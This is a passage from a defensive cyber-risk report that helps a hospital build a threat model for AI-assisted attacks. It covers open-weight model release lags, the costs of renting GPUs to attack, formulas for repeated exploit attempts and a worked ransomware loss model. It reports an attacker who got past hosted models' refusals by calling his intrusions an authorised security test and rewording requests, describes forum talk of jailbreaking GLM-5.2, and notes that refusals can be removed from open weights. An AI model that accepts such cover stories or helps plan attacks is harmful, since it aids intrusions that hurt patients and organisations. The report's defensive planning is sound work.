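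Timing explains some of the shortfall. Software companies usually wait 90 days after a flaw is discovered before publishing it, so that users can update. A flaw found after 27 May was still inside that period when GLM-5.3's weights came out. The organisations that joined in June had a head start of at most 12 weeks. A hospital outside the programme benefits only after its suppliers have written the patches and its own staff have installed them, so its deployment time has to include both.

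Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave its security partners a head start of only 11 days. Anthropic had found that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so a partner that found one on the first day would typically still have been working on it when the head start ended. Z.ai also promised to keep the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but Axios reports that the company admitted it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still withholding the full model's weights.

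Besides the delay, Z.ai helped defenders by offering to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel. Unlike early access, this scanning can continue after release, although attackers then have the same model.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

American controls on the sale of advanced chips could lengthen the lag, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and training them takes a lot of computing power. But Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 without any chips from Nvidia, the main American supplier, according to Particle.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.2 Open-Weight Model Trained on Huawei Chips*. If that is true, the controls did not stop Z.ai from coming within four months of the best closed models on short tasks, though it might have come closer with better hardware.

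Limits on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could also slow the followers. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment. If Chinese developers depend on distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by blocking bulk use or by keeping their best models from the public. Mythos Preview is some evidence against relying on this. Anthropic never released it generally, yet in under five months Z.ai came close to matching its ability to write exploits, perhaps with help from the outputs of other models.

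Staged releases lengthen the lag when the developer of an open-weight model holds back the weights. If Z.ai had waited the usual 90 days, GLM-5.3 would have come out on 12 November, 219 days after Mythos Preview instead of 140. Z.ai was not obliged to wait even the 11 days it did, and a competitor could have released a similar model during a longer wait. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models, but American rules would have limited reach over a Chinese company.

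Further training, by contrast, can shorten the delay. A developer that can improve a model as much as Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, without building a new base model, can catch up in less time than usually passes between generations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the practice tasks, so better models may also speed up the training of their successors. It also reports that the model's ExploitBench score more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. A developer may therefore be unable to warn defenders of a new ability because it doesn't expect one, and someone who trains a downloaded model in private has no reason to warn them.

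### Why the next lag may be different

AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The closed models it used for comparison were all from February or earlier. GLM-5.3 has since repeated the exploit-writing part of the jump about as quickly as the estimate would suggest, but this single case does not show whether open-weight models will do the same for long attacks.

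Measured lags are also biased towards abilities that are easy to match. Nobody can record a lag until an open-weight model has caught up, so the abilities that take longest are missing from the figures. A planner who averages only the completed cases will expect open-weight models to match the difficult abilities sooner than they do.

Progress in open-weight models can also be abrupt. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited Kimi K3's failure to complete any exploit on ExploitBench as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might be exaggerated. By the end of September, Anthropic had published GLM-5.3's successes on the same flaws. The lag also depends on decisions by a few companies. It would grow if Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing their best weights, and fall to zero if somebody stole or leaked a leading closed model's weights.

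The hospital should therefore recalculate its dates whenever an open-weight model does well on the kind of attack the hospital fears, or a developer announces that it will release weights. Such an announcement may leave little time to prepare. On 14 August 2026, a defender who had waited for Z.ai's announcement had less than 11 days to finish any defences.

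## Costing attacks when no provider sets limits

Once a model's weights are public, what an attacker does with them depends partly on money. An attacker running a private copy has no provider-imposed rate limit or spending cap and no account to lose, but a budget in dollars is still a more realistic assumption for the threat model than unlimited attempts. With unlimited attempts, any attack that could ever work would eventually succeed, so every defence would look useless. Public prices are good enough to estimate the budget.

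### What still limits an attacker

The attacker's computers have to hold the whole model in memory. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* gives about 753 billion weights for GLM-5.2, which has the same design as GLM-5.3. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 1,507 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Attackers can save memory by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the model somewhat worse.

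Processor time is less of a problem than memory. GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so hardware large enough to hold the model can usually run many attacks at once. Electricity is an even smaller expense. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, which costs about $1.50 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

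Skilled labour is harder to buy. noze notes that people had to check CyberGym's 759 crashes by hand to confirm 9 new flaws. If each crash took half an hour to check, each confirmed flaw would take about 42 hours of expert time.

The target also limits the attacker, because a defender who notices a failed attempt can lock an account, patch a server or disconnect a machine.

### Renting, buying or using a host

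EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses the lower price and assumes that the attacker rents GPUs in groups of eight, which leaves some memory for the text the model is working on. At the advertised price, every cost in the table would be 29% higher.

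| Size of each weight in GLM-5.3 | Memory for the weights | H100s rented | Rent per hour | Rent per day | How long $10,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, as published | 1,507 GB | 24 | $66 | $1,578 | 6 days |
| 8 bits | 753 GB | 16 | $44 | $1,052 | 9½ days |
| 4 bits | 377 GB | 8 | $22 | $526 | 19 days |

Buying a server saves an attacker money only in a long campaign. Suppose a server with eight H100s costs $250,000 to buy or $22 an hour to rent, and the owner pays $1.50 an hour for electricity. The purchase then pays for itself after about 17 months of constant use. Some attackers would still buy for shorter campaigns, because a rental company keeps billing records and can shut a machine down.

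A third-party host is cheapest for occasional use. Doubleword, which hosts open-weight models, charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for immediate answers from GLM-5.3 Flash. For the full GLM-5.3, it charges $1.40 and $4.40, the same as Z.ai. Batch jobs on the full model, for customers who can wait, are half that price. An attacker could use batch jobs to search thousands of files for flaws, but they are less suitable for a break-in because each command depends on the result of the last. The attacker would also have to accept any logging and account checks the host applies.

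### What $10,000 buys

AISI published the cost of its runs on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Runs for $10,000 | Average progress in the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | 117 | Beyond step 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | 117 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | 217 | Stalled at step 11 |
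| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 8,403 | Less far than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Cheaper models save an attacker money on tasks they can complete. On short tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. On the long attack, however, most of V4-Pro's 8,403 runs could stop at the same obstacle, and an attacker who needs the patient records gains little from reaching that early step thousands of times.

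All these figures use the developers' own hosted prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, and notes that the real cost of computing may differ. The cost depends heavily on how a host charges for cached input, which is text its servers have already processed. At Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.3, 100 million tokens would cost $140 if they were all new input and $26 if they were all cached. Agent software resends the model's history at every step, so a large share of the tokens in a long attack can be cached.

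For an attacker with a single target, a private copy can cost much more per run than a hosted model, because the attacker pays for the hardware even when most of it is idle. Suppose one attack takes eight hours and has 16 H100s to itself. The rent is $351, so $10,000 buys 28 runs instead of the 217 it would buy at the hosted price. If the same machines can handle ten attacks at once without slowing down, each costs $35, so an attacker who targets many organisations at once may pay less than the hosted price.

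### The $20.40 browser exploit

The lowest reported price comes from Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. In a news summary dated 30 September 2026, Le Fil IA reports that GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, and concludes that anyone can now have this ability for the price of a lunch.

Vonk's fuller account of the report by Fasano and colleagues supports the figure but not the conclusion. The model started from a known Chrome flaw, so it did not have to discover one. One of Anthropic's researchers spent 20 minutes on the session, and the model ran for eight hours. Those eight hours would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. That figure excludes the researcher's time, which would add $50 at an assumed $150 an hour. It also covers only one successful session, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would spend on failed attempts before getting a similar result.

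Even so, the price has probably fallen a lot. In an earlier experiment, the researcher Pedhapati used Claude Opus to build a Chrome exploit from the record of a patch. besthub.dev's *Claude Opus Demonstrates AI‑Assisted Chrome Exploit Chain Construction* puts the cost at $2,283 for 2.3 billion tokens, plus 20 hours of human guidance over a week. The model lost track of long conversations and got stuck in loops, so someone had to keep giving it information from a debugging tool.

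Anthropic's session cost about a hundredth as much in computing as that experiment and took a sixtieth of the human time. The flaws and the researchers were different, so these ratios are only a rough guide to progress. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each, which is between the two. At $150 an hour, labour would have cost more than computing in both Chrome experiments, so a budget that covers only tokens would leave out more than half the expense.

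None of these sums would deter someone who expected to profit. Google pays up to $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit chain, according to theslop-news, and criminal buyers may pay more.

### Paying for repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *c*/*p*. GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete V8 exploits in 410 attempts, so *p* is about 12.2%. At that rate, an attacker would need 8.2 attempts on average to succeed, and 24 for a 95% chance of success. If an attempt costs $100, including some human attention, a success costs $820 on average, and an attacker would need a budget of $2,400 for a 95% chance.

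The same formula shows when a model that is cheaper per run costs more per completed attack. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs. If each run cost $46, as GLM-5.2's did, a completed attack would cost $460 on average. At $1.19 a run, V4-Pro would be cheaper if it finished more than once in 387 runs. But if V4-Pro can never get past some step, spending more on runs won't complete the attack.

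The formula overstates the attacker's chance of success when some targets are much harder than others, and the 12.2% doesn't show how evenly GLM-5.3's successes were spread across targets. The table gives the chance of exploiting one randomly chosen flaw under three possible spreads.

| Attempts at the same flaw | All flaws equally hard | 30% of flaws exploitable, each 41% of the time | 12% of flaws exploitable, every time |
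|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 32% | 24% | 12% |
| 8 | 65% | 30% | 12% |
| 24 | 96% | 30% | 12% |

Results from ExploitGym suggest that real targets vary widely in difficulty. GLM-5.3's two-hour success rate there was about 12%, close to the V8 figure. If six hours were equivalent to three independent two-hour attempts, the model should have solved about 278 of the 869 tasks, but it solved only 130, according to Z.ai's own results as listed by SemiAnalysis. One long attempt isn't the same as three fresh starts, but the shortfall is large enough to suggest that most of the unsolved tasks were beyond the model.

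Extra time was also less productive. With a two-hour limit on each task, the attempts took at most 17 hours of running time per task solved. Giving the remaining 764 tasks another four hours each would take up to 122 hours per additional success. A sensible attacker would therefore give up early on a difficult flaw and try another.

This helps a hospital that an attacker has singled out, because the attacker can spend the whole budget without getting in if the hospital's systems are among the hard ones. It doesn't help hospitals as a group, because someone who makes one attempt on each of 24 randomly chosen targets can still expect about three successes in every column of the table. A criminal who will take money from any victim can therefore rely on *c*/*p*, but an attacker who wants one particular hospital can't.

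The formula also assumes that failure has no consequences, which may not be true on a live network. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance *d* of getting the attacker shut out for good. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of getting in is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With *p* at 12.2%, the attacker eventually gets in 74% of the time if the defender catches one failed attempt in 20, 41% if it catches one in five, and 22% if it catches half. More money doesn't raise these figures, because getting caught ends the attack before the money runs out. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so a budget based on results from them should cover only attempts that the hospital would fail to notice.

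### Whether the cost of computing keeps attackers out

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that weights alone are of little use, because an attacker also needs good agent software and enough computing power to run the model. Lambert guessed that a model with 8 trillion weights, which might be the size of Mythos, would need on the order of 100 H100s, at a total cost of about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can afford that than can download a file, so an open-weight Mythos would strengthen the best attackers without giving every teenager the same capability.

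Lambert's estimate was reasonable for a model of that size. At one byte per weight, 8 trillion weights would fill 100 H100s, which would rent for about $6,600 a day at October's price. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits with less than a tenth as many weights. Stored at the same precision, it needs 16 H100s, which would rent for about $1,050 a day. Lambert had warned readers not to treat the estimates as fact. His general point about cost still holds, but the barrier is roughly a tenth as high as he described.

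The argument about tools has also weakened, because thousands of copies of ARTEX exist and an attacker can start with working agent software. Good tools still matter, and Anthropic's researchers probably got more from GLM-5.3 Flash in 20 minutes than a beginner would.

Computing costs would limit, but not prevent, an attack by someone with a few thousand dollars. jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash continuously. At one byte each, the model's 320 billion weights fit on four 96-gigabyte workstation GPUs. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* gives a typical price of about $1.46 an hour for such a GPU in mid-November 2026. Four of them cost about $140 a day, $4,200 a month or $51,000 a year. jyn is right about a campaign of days or weeks, but few people could pay for a year out of savings. If the four GPUs worked as fast as Z.ai's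 servers, the eight-hour Chrome session would cost about $47 on them, so running it privately would add less than $30.

Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That has not happened yet. GLM-5.3 is still well behind Mythos 5 at exploitation, and even at half a byte per weight it needs 377 gigabytes of memory. The GB10, a chip for desktop machines, has 119 gigabytes, according to overfeed.news's list. But GLM-5.3 Flash would fit across two GB10 machines with some memory to spare, so planners should not expect hardware to keep capable models from small attackers for long.

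Lambert's objection barely applies to a large criminal group or a state agency. Running GLM-5.3 on 16 rented H100s for a year would cost about $384,000, which one large ransom could cover. Such a group is short of people. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes attackers who supervise teams of AI agents and check on them only occasionally, with no provider monitoring the model. If that works, the same staff can attack many more organisations, and the computing bill is small compared with the wages it saves.

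A hospital can use the price of hardware to estimate how long a small attacker could keep going. For a large attacker, it should assume that computing power is always available and base its estimate on how many skilled people the attacker has and how many failed attempts hospital staff would catch.

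## Writing the threat model, with a worked example

Estimates of a model's capability, release date and running cost help a hospital only once it connects them to a particular attacker, a way in and a loss. It does this by building a threat model in a set order. The planner lists the assets, chooses the attackers, and assigns each attacker a form of model access, a capability level, a budget and a date. They then trace the routes from each attacker to the assets, mark the steps that AI changes, estimate likelihood and loss, and record what evidence would change each entry.

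The example is an invented regional hospital group. Staff who work from home log in through a remote-access gateway, a server that anyone on the internet can reach. When the gateway's supplier publishes a security fix, the group takes 30 days to test and install it.

AI companies use a similar procedure to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the approach shared by members of this industry body, such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It recommends three things that a hospital can also do: trace an attack step by step, state what tools and skills the attacker needs, and look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers usually get stuck and AI could help them most.

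The hospital shouldn't base its threat model on the AI companies' danger thresholds. Most of these cover either helping unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks or attacking from start to finish without human help. Several apply only to well-protected targets. One of Meta's, for example, is an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network. A model that can't do that could still get through a gateway that is 30 days behind on its patches. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the companies rarely set thresholds for highly skilled attackers, so the hospital has to add those attackers to its threat model.

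### Assets

The group's most important asset is its ability to treat patients, which depends on its scheduling, imaging and medication systems. Its other assets are patient records, backups, and the administrator accounts that control everything else. The gateway holds nothing valuable, so the threat model should list it as an attack route.

For each asset, the planner notes what would happen if an attacker read it, changed it or made it unavailable. Harm to patients needs its own entry, such as "the emergency department turns ambulances away for more than 12 hours". If the planner converts every harm into money, a defence that mainly protects patients may look too expensive.

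### Five tiers of attacker

The tiers below loosely follow a five-level scale used in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The scale runs from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The criminal crew's size and budget also come from that paper, but the other sizes and budgets are assumptions.

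| Tier | People and budget | Model access | Capability and date to enter | If only guarded hosted models existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Novice | One person, under $1,000 | Ready-made safeguard-free model on a home computer, or a paid service running a larger one | Small models' scores at home, GLM-5.3's through the service; now | Much weaker, unless a cover story gets past the provider |
| 2. Skilled individual | One to three people, $10,000 | Altered copy on rented processors | GLM-5.3's published scores; now | Slower, but able to do much of the work by hand |
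| 3. Criminal crew | About ten people, $1 million | Private copy with agent software, plus stolen hosted accounts | GLM-5.3's scores now; today's best hosted models' scores four to seven months after their release | Fewer attacks, and a record of them at the provider |
| 4. Large gang or state contractor | Dozens of people, $10 million | Downloaded model, trained further on the group's own attacks | Above GLM-5.3's published scores; now | Somewhat weaker |
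| 5. State | Hundreds of people, ample computing | Its own model, trained for the purpose | Equal to the best hosted models; now | No change |

The fourth tier is separate from the third because further training needs data. NTIA's *Public Safety*, an earlier assessment by a US government agency, notes that fine-tuning for cyber operations would most help attackers who operate often enough to have plenty of data and space to experiment. A crew of ten probably doesn't have enough of either.

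Safeguards on hosted models matter most in the first three tiers. They don't constrain a state that trains its own model, so a hospital that worries only about states can skip the argument about guarded and safeguard-free models. Few hospitals are in that position. The rest of the example follows the criminal crew, which will demand a ransom from any organisation it can break into.

### The route and the steps AI changes

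Murray and colleagues divide attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. One of their nine scenarios closely resembles the hospital's problem. In it, a crew of about ten finds an internet-facing device with a known flaw, breaks in, copies sensitive files, encrypts the originals and demands payment. The victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees and basic security, so the figures are only a starting point for a hospital group.

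The second column below gives Murray and colleagues' estimate of the most likely success rate for each step without useful AI help, if the earlier steps have worked. The third column is an assumption made for this example.

| Step | Without AI help | With unrestricted AI help | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through the device | 60% | 75% | The model adapts the exploit when it fails |
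| Run malicious code | 50% | 65% | The model rewrites code that security software blocks |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 80% | The model checks more possible weaknesses |
| Find important systems | 85% | 85% | – |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 70% | Small, because the network's layout sets the limit |
| Collect sensitive files | 90% | 90% | – |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 90% | – |
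| Copy the files out | 85% | 85% | – |
| Encrypt systems and defeat backups | 80% | 80% | – |
| **Whole attack** | **6.4%** | **12.8%** | |

No single step's chance of success rises by more than 15 percentage points, but the chance of completing the attack doubles because the improvements multiply. A planner who looks at each step separately could easily conclude that AI makes little difference.

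The small change for moving between machines is based on answers that Murray and colleagues obtained from AI models playing security experts. According to those answers, a properly divided network stops an attacker however good the attacker's advice is. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, and Travis Lanham, who runs technology at the security company Armadin, takes a different view. He told Axios that GLM-5.2 can help attackers find creative ways to move around once they are inside. The hospital can settle the question for its own network by testing it.

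### Likelihood and loss

The 30-day delay matters because criminals study security fixes to find the underlying flaws. A working exploit is usually available on criminal forums within a week of the fix, according to a 2023 British government report cited by Murray and colleagues. The hospital is therefore exposed for about 23 days after each fix even if no attacker uses AI. If a model can produce the exploit in one day, the exposure grows to 29 days.

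| Input | Without AI help | With unrestricted AI help | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious gateway fixes per year | 4 | 4 | Assumption |
| Day on which crews have an exploit | 7 | 1 | British report; assumption for AI |
| Days exposed per year | 92 | 116 | Calculated |
| Attempts per 50 exposed days | 1 | 1.5 | Assumption |
| Attempts per year | 1.84 | 3.48 | Calculated |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 12.8% | Murray and colleagues; assumption for AI |
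| Cost of a successful attack | $10 million | $10 million | Assumption |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$1.18 million** | **$4.45 million** | Calculated |

Unrestricted AI help makes the expected loss almost four times as large. The higher success rate doubles the loss, and the larger number of attempts raises it by half. The faster exploit raises it by only 26%, because the hospital was so slow that criminals already had over three weeks to attack it.

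Murray and colleagues assume, as the last column does, that attackers can use everything the model is capable of. They suggest that later work could add a factor for how often safeguards prevent this. If *s* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets unrestricted help, and everyone else gets none, then

expected loss = (1 − *s*) × loss without AI + *s* × loss with unrestricted AI

The value of *s* is 100% for a safeguard-free model that every crew uses, but for a guarded hosted model it depends on the provider. OpenAI's strengthened blocking of GPT-5.6 Sol supports a figure of 10% or less. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an incident that supports a figure of 90% or more. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two hosted models from late 2025, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that the work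 was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each objection by rewording the request.

The next table gives the expected annual loss for four patching speeds. The two middle columns are for the case where crews can get AI help only from an equally capable hosted model with safeguards.

| Days to install a fix | No AI help | Guarded, 10% get through | Guarded, 90% get through | Safeguard-free |
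|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1.18m | $1.50m | $4.12m | $4.45m |
| 14 | $0.36m | $0.52m | $1.83m | $1.99m |
| 7 | $0 | $0.09m | $0.83m | $0.92m |
| 2 | $0 | $0.02m | $0.14m | $0.15m |

The zeros are too optimistic, since some crews would have an exploit before the seventh day, but the comparison is still useful for decisions. Suppose installing fixes within 7 days instead of 30 would cost the group $600,000 a year. It would save $1.18 million a year even if no criminal used AI, so the group should do it whatever it believes about safeguards.

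Suppose cutting patching time from 7 days to 2 would cost another $500,000 a year. It would save $770,000 if attackers use safeguard-free models, but less than $80,000 if they use a well-guarded hosted model. The faster patching is worth the money only if attackers have unrestricted help in at least 65% of attempts. The assumption about which models attackers use therefore matters more to a hospital that already patches quickly, because a slow one has enough reason to improve under either assumption.

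### How far to trust the numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on this ransomware scenario, while AI models simulating experts produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

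Each step's success rate is also highly uncertain. If every step succeeded at the lowest rate in Murray and colleagues' ranges, the whole attack would work 0.1% of the time without AI. At the highest rates, it would work 43% of the time. Neither extreme is likely, but the example multiplies only the most likely values, so its result doesn't show this spread. Murray and colleagues instead draw thousands of random combinations from the ranges and report the distribution of results. A hospital can do the same in a spreadsheet.

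*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post based on workshops of this kind, reports that experts seem to find narrow questions about single steps easier to answer than a question about total risk. It also questions whether this benefit remains once the answers are combined into one figure, so the hospital should trust comparisons between rows of its table more than any one dollar amount. An error in the assumed cost of an attack changes every row by the same proportion, so it can't change which patching speed is safest, but it can change whether faster patching is worth the price.

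The quantitative models also leave out how defenders respond. Murray and colleagues omitted this deliberately, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, and they list it among their limitations. A hospital whose supplier starts using AI to find and fix gateway flaws might have fewer dangerous flaws over time, or might first receive a rush of fixes that it struggles to install.

### What marginal-risk analysis adds

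Subtracting one column of the loss table from another gives an estimate of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for doing this carefully. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

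The harm a safeguard-free model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. With 30-day patching, it adds about $3.3 million a year compared with no AI at all, about $2.9 million compared with a hosted model whose safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and about $0.3 million if those safeguards stop only 10%. Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the example and still disagree about whether open-weight models are dangerous, because one is comparing them with a well-guarded model and the other with a badly guarded one. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

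In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, the automated search for flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model. They said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Project Glasswing's partners meet that condition, but a hospital with a 30-day patch cycle doesn't. Open-weight models have also improved so much since then that the finding is weak evidence about the risk from GLM-5.3.

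NTIA likewise found the added cyber risk unclear and thought it probably varied with the kind of attack and the attacker's existing skill, which is a good reason to estimate each tier and route separately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made on release day isn't enough to predict how much harm will follow, because people can train the model further and build better tools around it. The hospital should therefore repeat the comparison when the tools change, even if no new model has come out.

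### Recording what would change each entry

Every entry needs a reason, a review date and a note of the evidence that would change it. Otherwise, staff who inherit the document can't tell a measurement from a guess.

| Entry | Value now | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the crew's model | GLM-5.3's published scores | A better open-weight model, or tests showing large gains from further training |
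| Date of the next improvement | Four to seven months after the best hosted models | A developer announces, delays or cancels a release |
| Day on which crews have an exploit | Day 1 | Investigators date the first attacks on similar gateways |
| Share of attempts with unrestricted help | 10% to 100% | Model files recovered from attackers, or new tests of providers' safeguards |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 12.8% | A test on a copy of the group's own network |
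| Cost of a successful attack | $10 million | The group's accounts after an outage, or a recovery exercise |

Some evidence arrives with little warning. For example, when Z.ai announced that it would delay GLM-5.3's weights, planners could replace an estimated date with a nearly certain one. Planners should review the capability entry when AISI or CAISI publishes new evaluations.

The group should also decide in advance how large a change has to be before it reopens the plan. In the example, moving the exploit date from day 1 to day 3 lowers the expected loss at 30-day patching by only 7%, so the plan can stay as it is. At 7-day patching, the same change lowers the expected loss by a third, and the annual saving from 2-day patching falls from about $770,000 to about $610,000. The saving is still more than the $500,000 price, but 2-day patching would then be worth buying only if attackers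 had unrestricted help in at least 81% of attempts, instead of 65%.

### The dispute over planning for the worst case

Saxe argued in June 2026 that the private use of open-weight models was the real security emergency. An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves a record with the provider, which could later expose the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had discouraged many attackers from using AI agents. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was good enough for long tasks and attackers could run it privately. He expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

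Some early support for this came from Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. But the public record still contains no proven break-in that used a privately run, safeguard-free model.

The case from Addis Ababa is evidence against Saxe's view that logging discourages attackers. The hacker left more than 1,000 sessions on two providers' systems and kept going. OALABS, the research group that reported the case, learned about him from a copy of his working files that he had left on a hacked server along with his CV. But he was careless, and Saxe's argument is mainly about attackers who have something to lose from exposure. The case still shows that stronger hosted models can be abused, and that a planner who considers only downloaded models will miss some real attackers.

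Lambert objects to the alarm itself. In April, he wrote in Interconnects that the reaction to Mythos had turned many separate unknowns into one broad policy recommendation, and that this could weaken cybersecurity. He was arguing against restrictions on open-weight models, but alarm can also distort a hospital's budget. A board frightened by reports of AI-discovered flaws might spend $500,000 on a product marketed as stopping unknown attacks and leave the gateway on its 30-day cycle, which in the example costs $1.18 million a year before any attacker uses AI.

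This objection is right about plans that assume the worst in every entry. If the attacker is a state with unlimited money, perfect tools and a reason to choose this hospital, every weakness looks equally urgent and the plan can't rank them. But assuming only that the attacker's model will refuse nothing is a much weaker assumption, because safeguard-free copies are free and common enough for a novice to have one. The planner can still assume that the attacker has a modest budget, limited skill and little interest in any particular victim.

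Saxe and Uren disagree about how much safeguards on hosted models were achieving, but they draw similar practical conclusions, and neither position gives the hospital a reason to delay its patches. Uren thinks that the hacker could now get the same automation from a model on his own computer, and that trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to concentrate on tightening security. Saxe wants defenders and their suppliers to get the best models quickly, even if some attackers get them too.

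### Which assumption should govern

The hospital should assume a safeguard-free model for every step that an open-weight model can already perform, or is likely to be able to perform before the hospital replaces the defence. It should count on a provider's safeguards only for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. Even then, it should use a range for how often attackers get past them, and stop counting on them from the date when an open-weight model is likely to catch up.

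How long a defence will last often determines whether its threat model can rely on a provider's safeguards. If open-weight models take seven months to match today's best hosted ones, those safeguards can help for at most about a fifth of a three-year defence's life, but they might cover the whole of a three-month monitoring contract.

Stronger hosted models need a separate entry. Suppose the best one would raise the hospital's expected loss to $7 million if every crew could use it freely. If crews had to choose between the hosted model and a private safeguard-free copy, the hosted model would be the greater danger only if its safeguards failed in more than 56% of attempts. In practice, a crew can try the hosted model first and use its private copy if the safeguards hold. If they fail 10% of the time, the expected loss is $4.70 million, slightly more than the $4.45 million from the private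 copy alone. The safeguard-free figure is therefore a minimum, and abuse of hosted models adds to it.

The number of attackers who use such a model is less certain, and it can change a decision. If only half of the crews that attack the gateway had unrestricted AI help, 2-day patching would save about $380,000 a year and would not be worth $500,000.

When both assumptions lead to the same decision, the planner can record that and move on. When they don't, the planner can work out the break-even share, as with the 65% above, and check whether the evidence shows that the true share is clearly above or below it. The evidence for 2-day patching doesn't show this. GLM-5.3 has turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, so the ability probably exists for some gateways, but nobody knows what share of crews use it. The group could reasonably move to 7-day patching now and look for a cheaper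 way to patch faster.

### Signs of a badly built threat model

The easiest fault to spot is describing an attacker only as "AI-powered". Unless the entry gives the attacker's budget, skill level and type of model access, nobody can say what the attacker can't do, so the entry can be used to justify any purchase. Another clear fault is listing a developer's refusal rate among the controls that protect the hospital, since an attacker can remove the refusals.

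A missing baseline is hard to notice. If the threat model gives the loss from AI-assisted attacks but not the loss from ordinary ones, readers will blame AI for problems that a slow patch cycle would cause anyway. The opposite mistake is to use last year's incident rate as the forecast, which assumes attackers' tools haven't changed.

Double counting can distort the result in either direction. If good backups lower both the chance that attackers can move between machines and the chance that encryption works, the planner may be counting the same backups twice. Murray and colleagues left some steps out of their scenarios to avoid this. A related mistake is to multiply a model's score on a complete attack by the success rates of the individual steps, which the score already includes.

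A planner can also test the threat model by changing one entry at a time. If replacing the criminal crew with a novice changes nothing else in the document, the tiers serve no purpose. If a small change to one guess reverses the main recommendation, the planner should include that in the report to the board. If every change still supports the product the hospital already planned to buy, someone probably wrote the threat model after making the decision.

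## Choosing defences that do not rely on the model's provider

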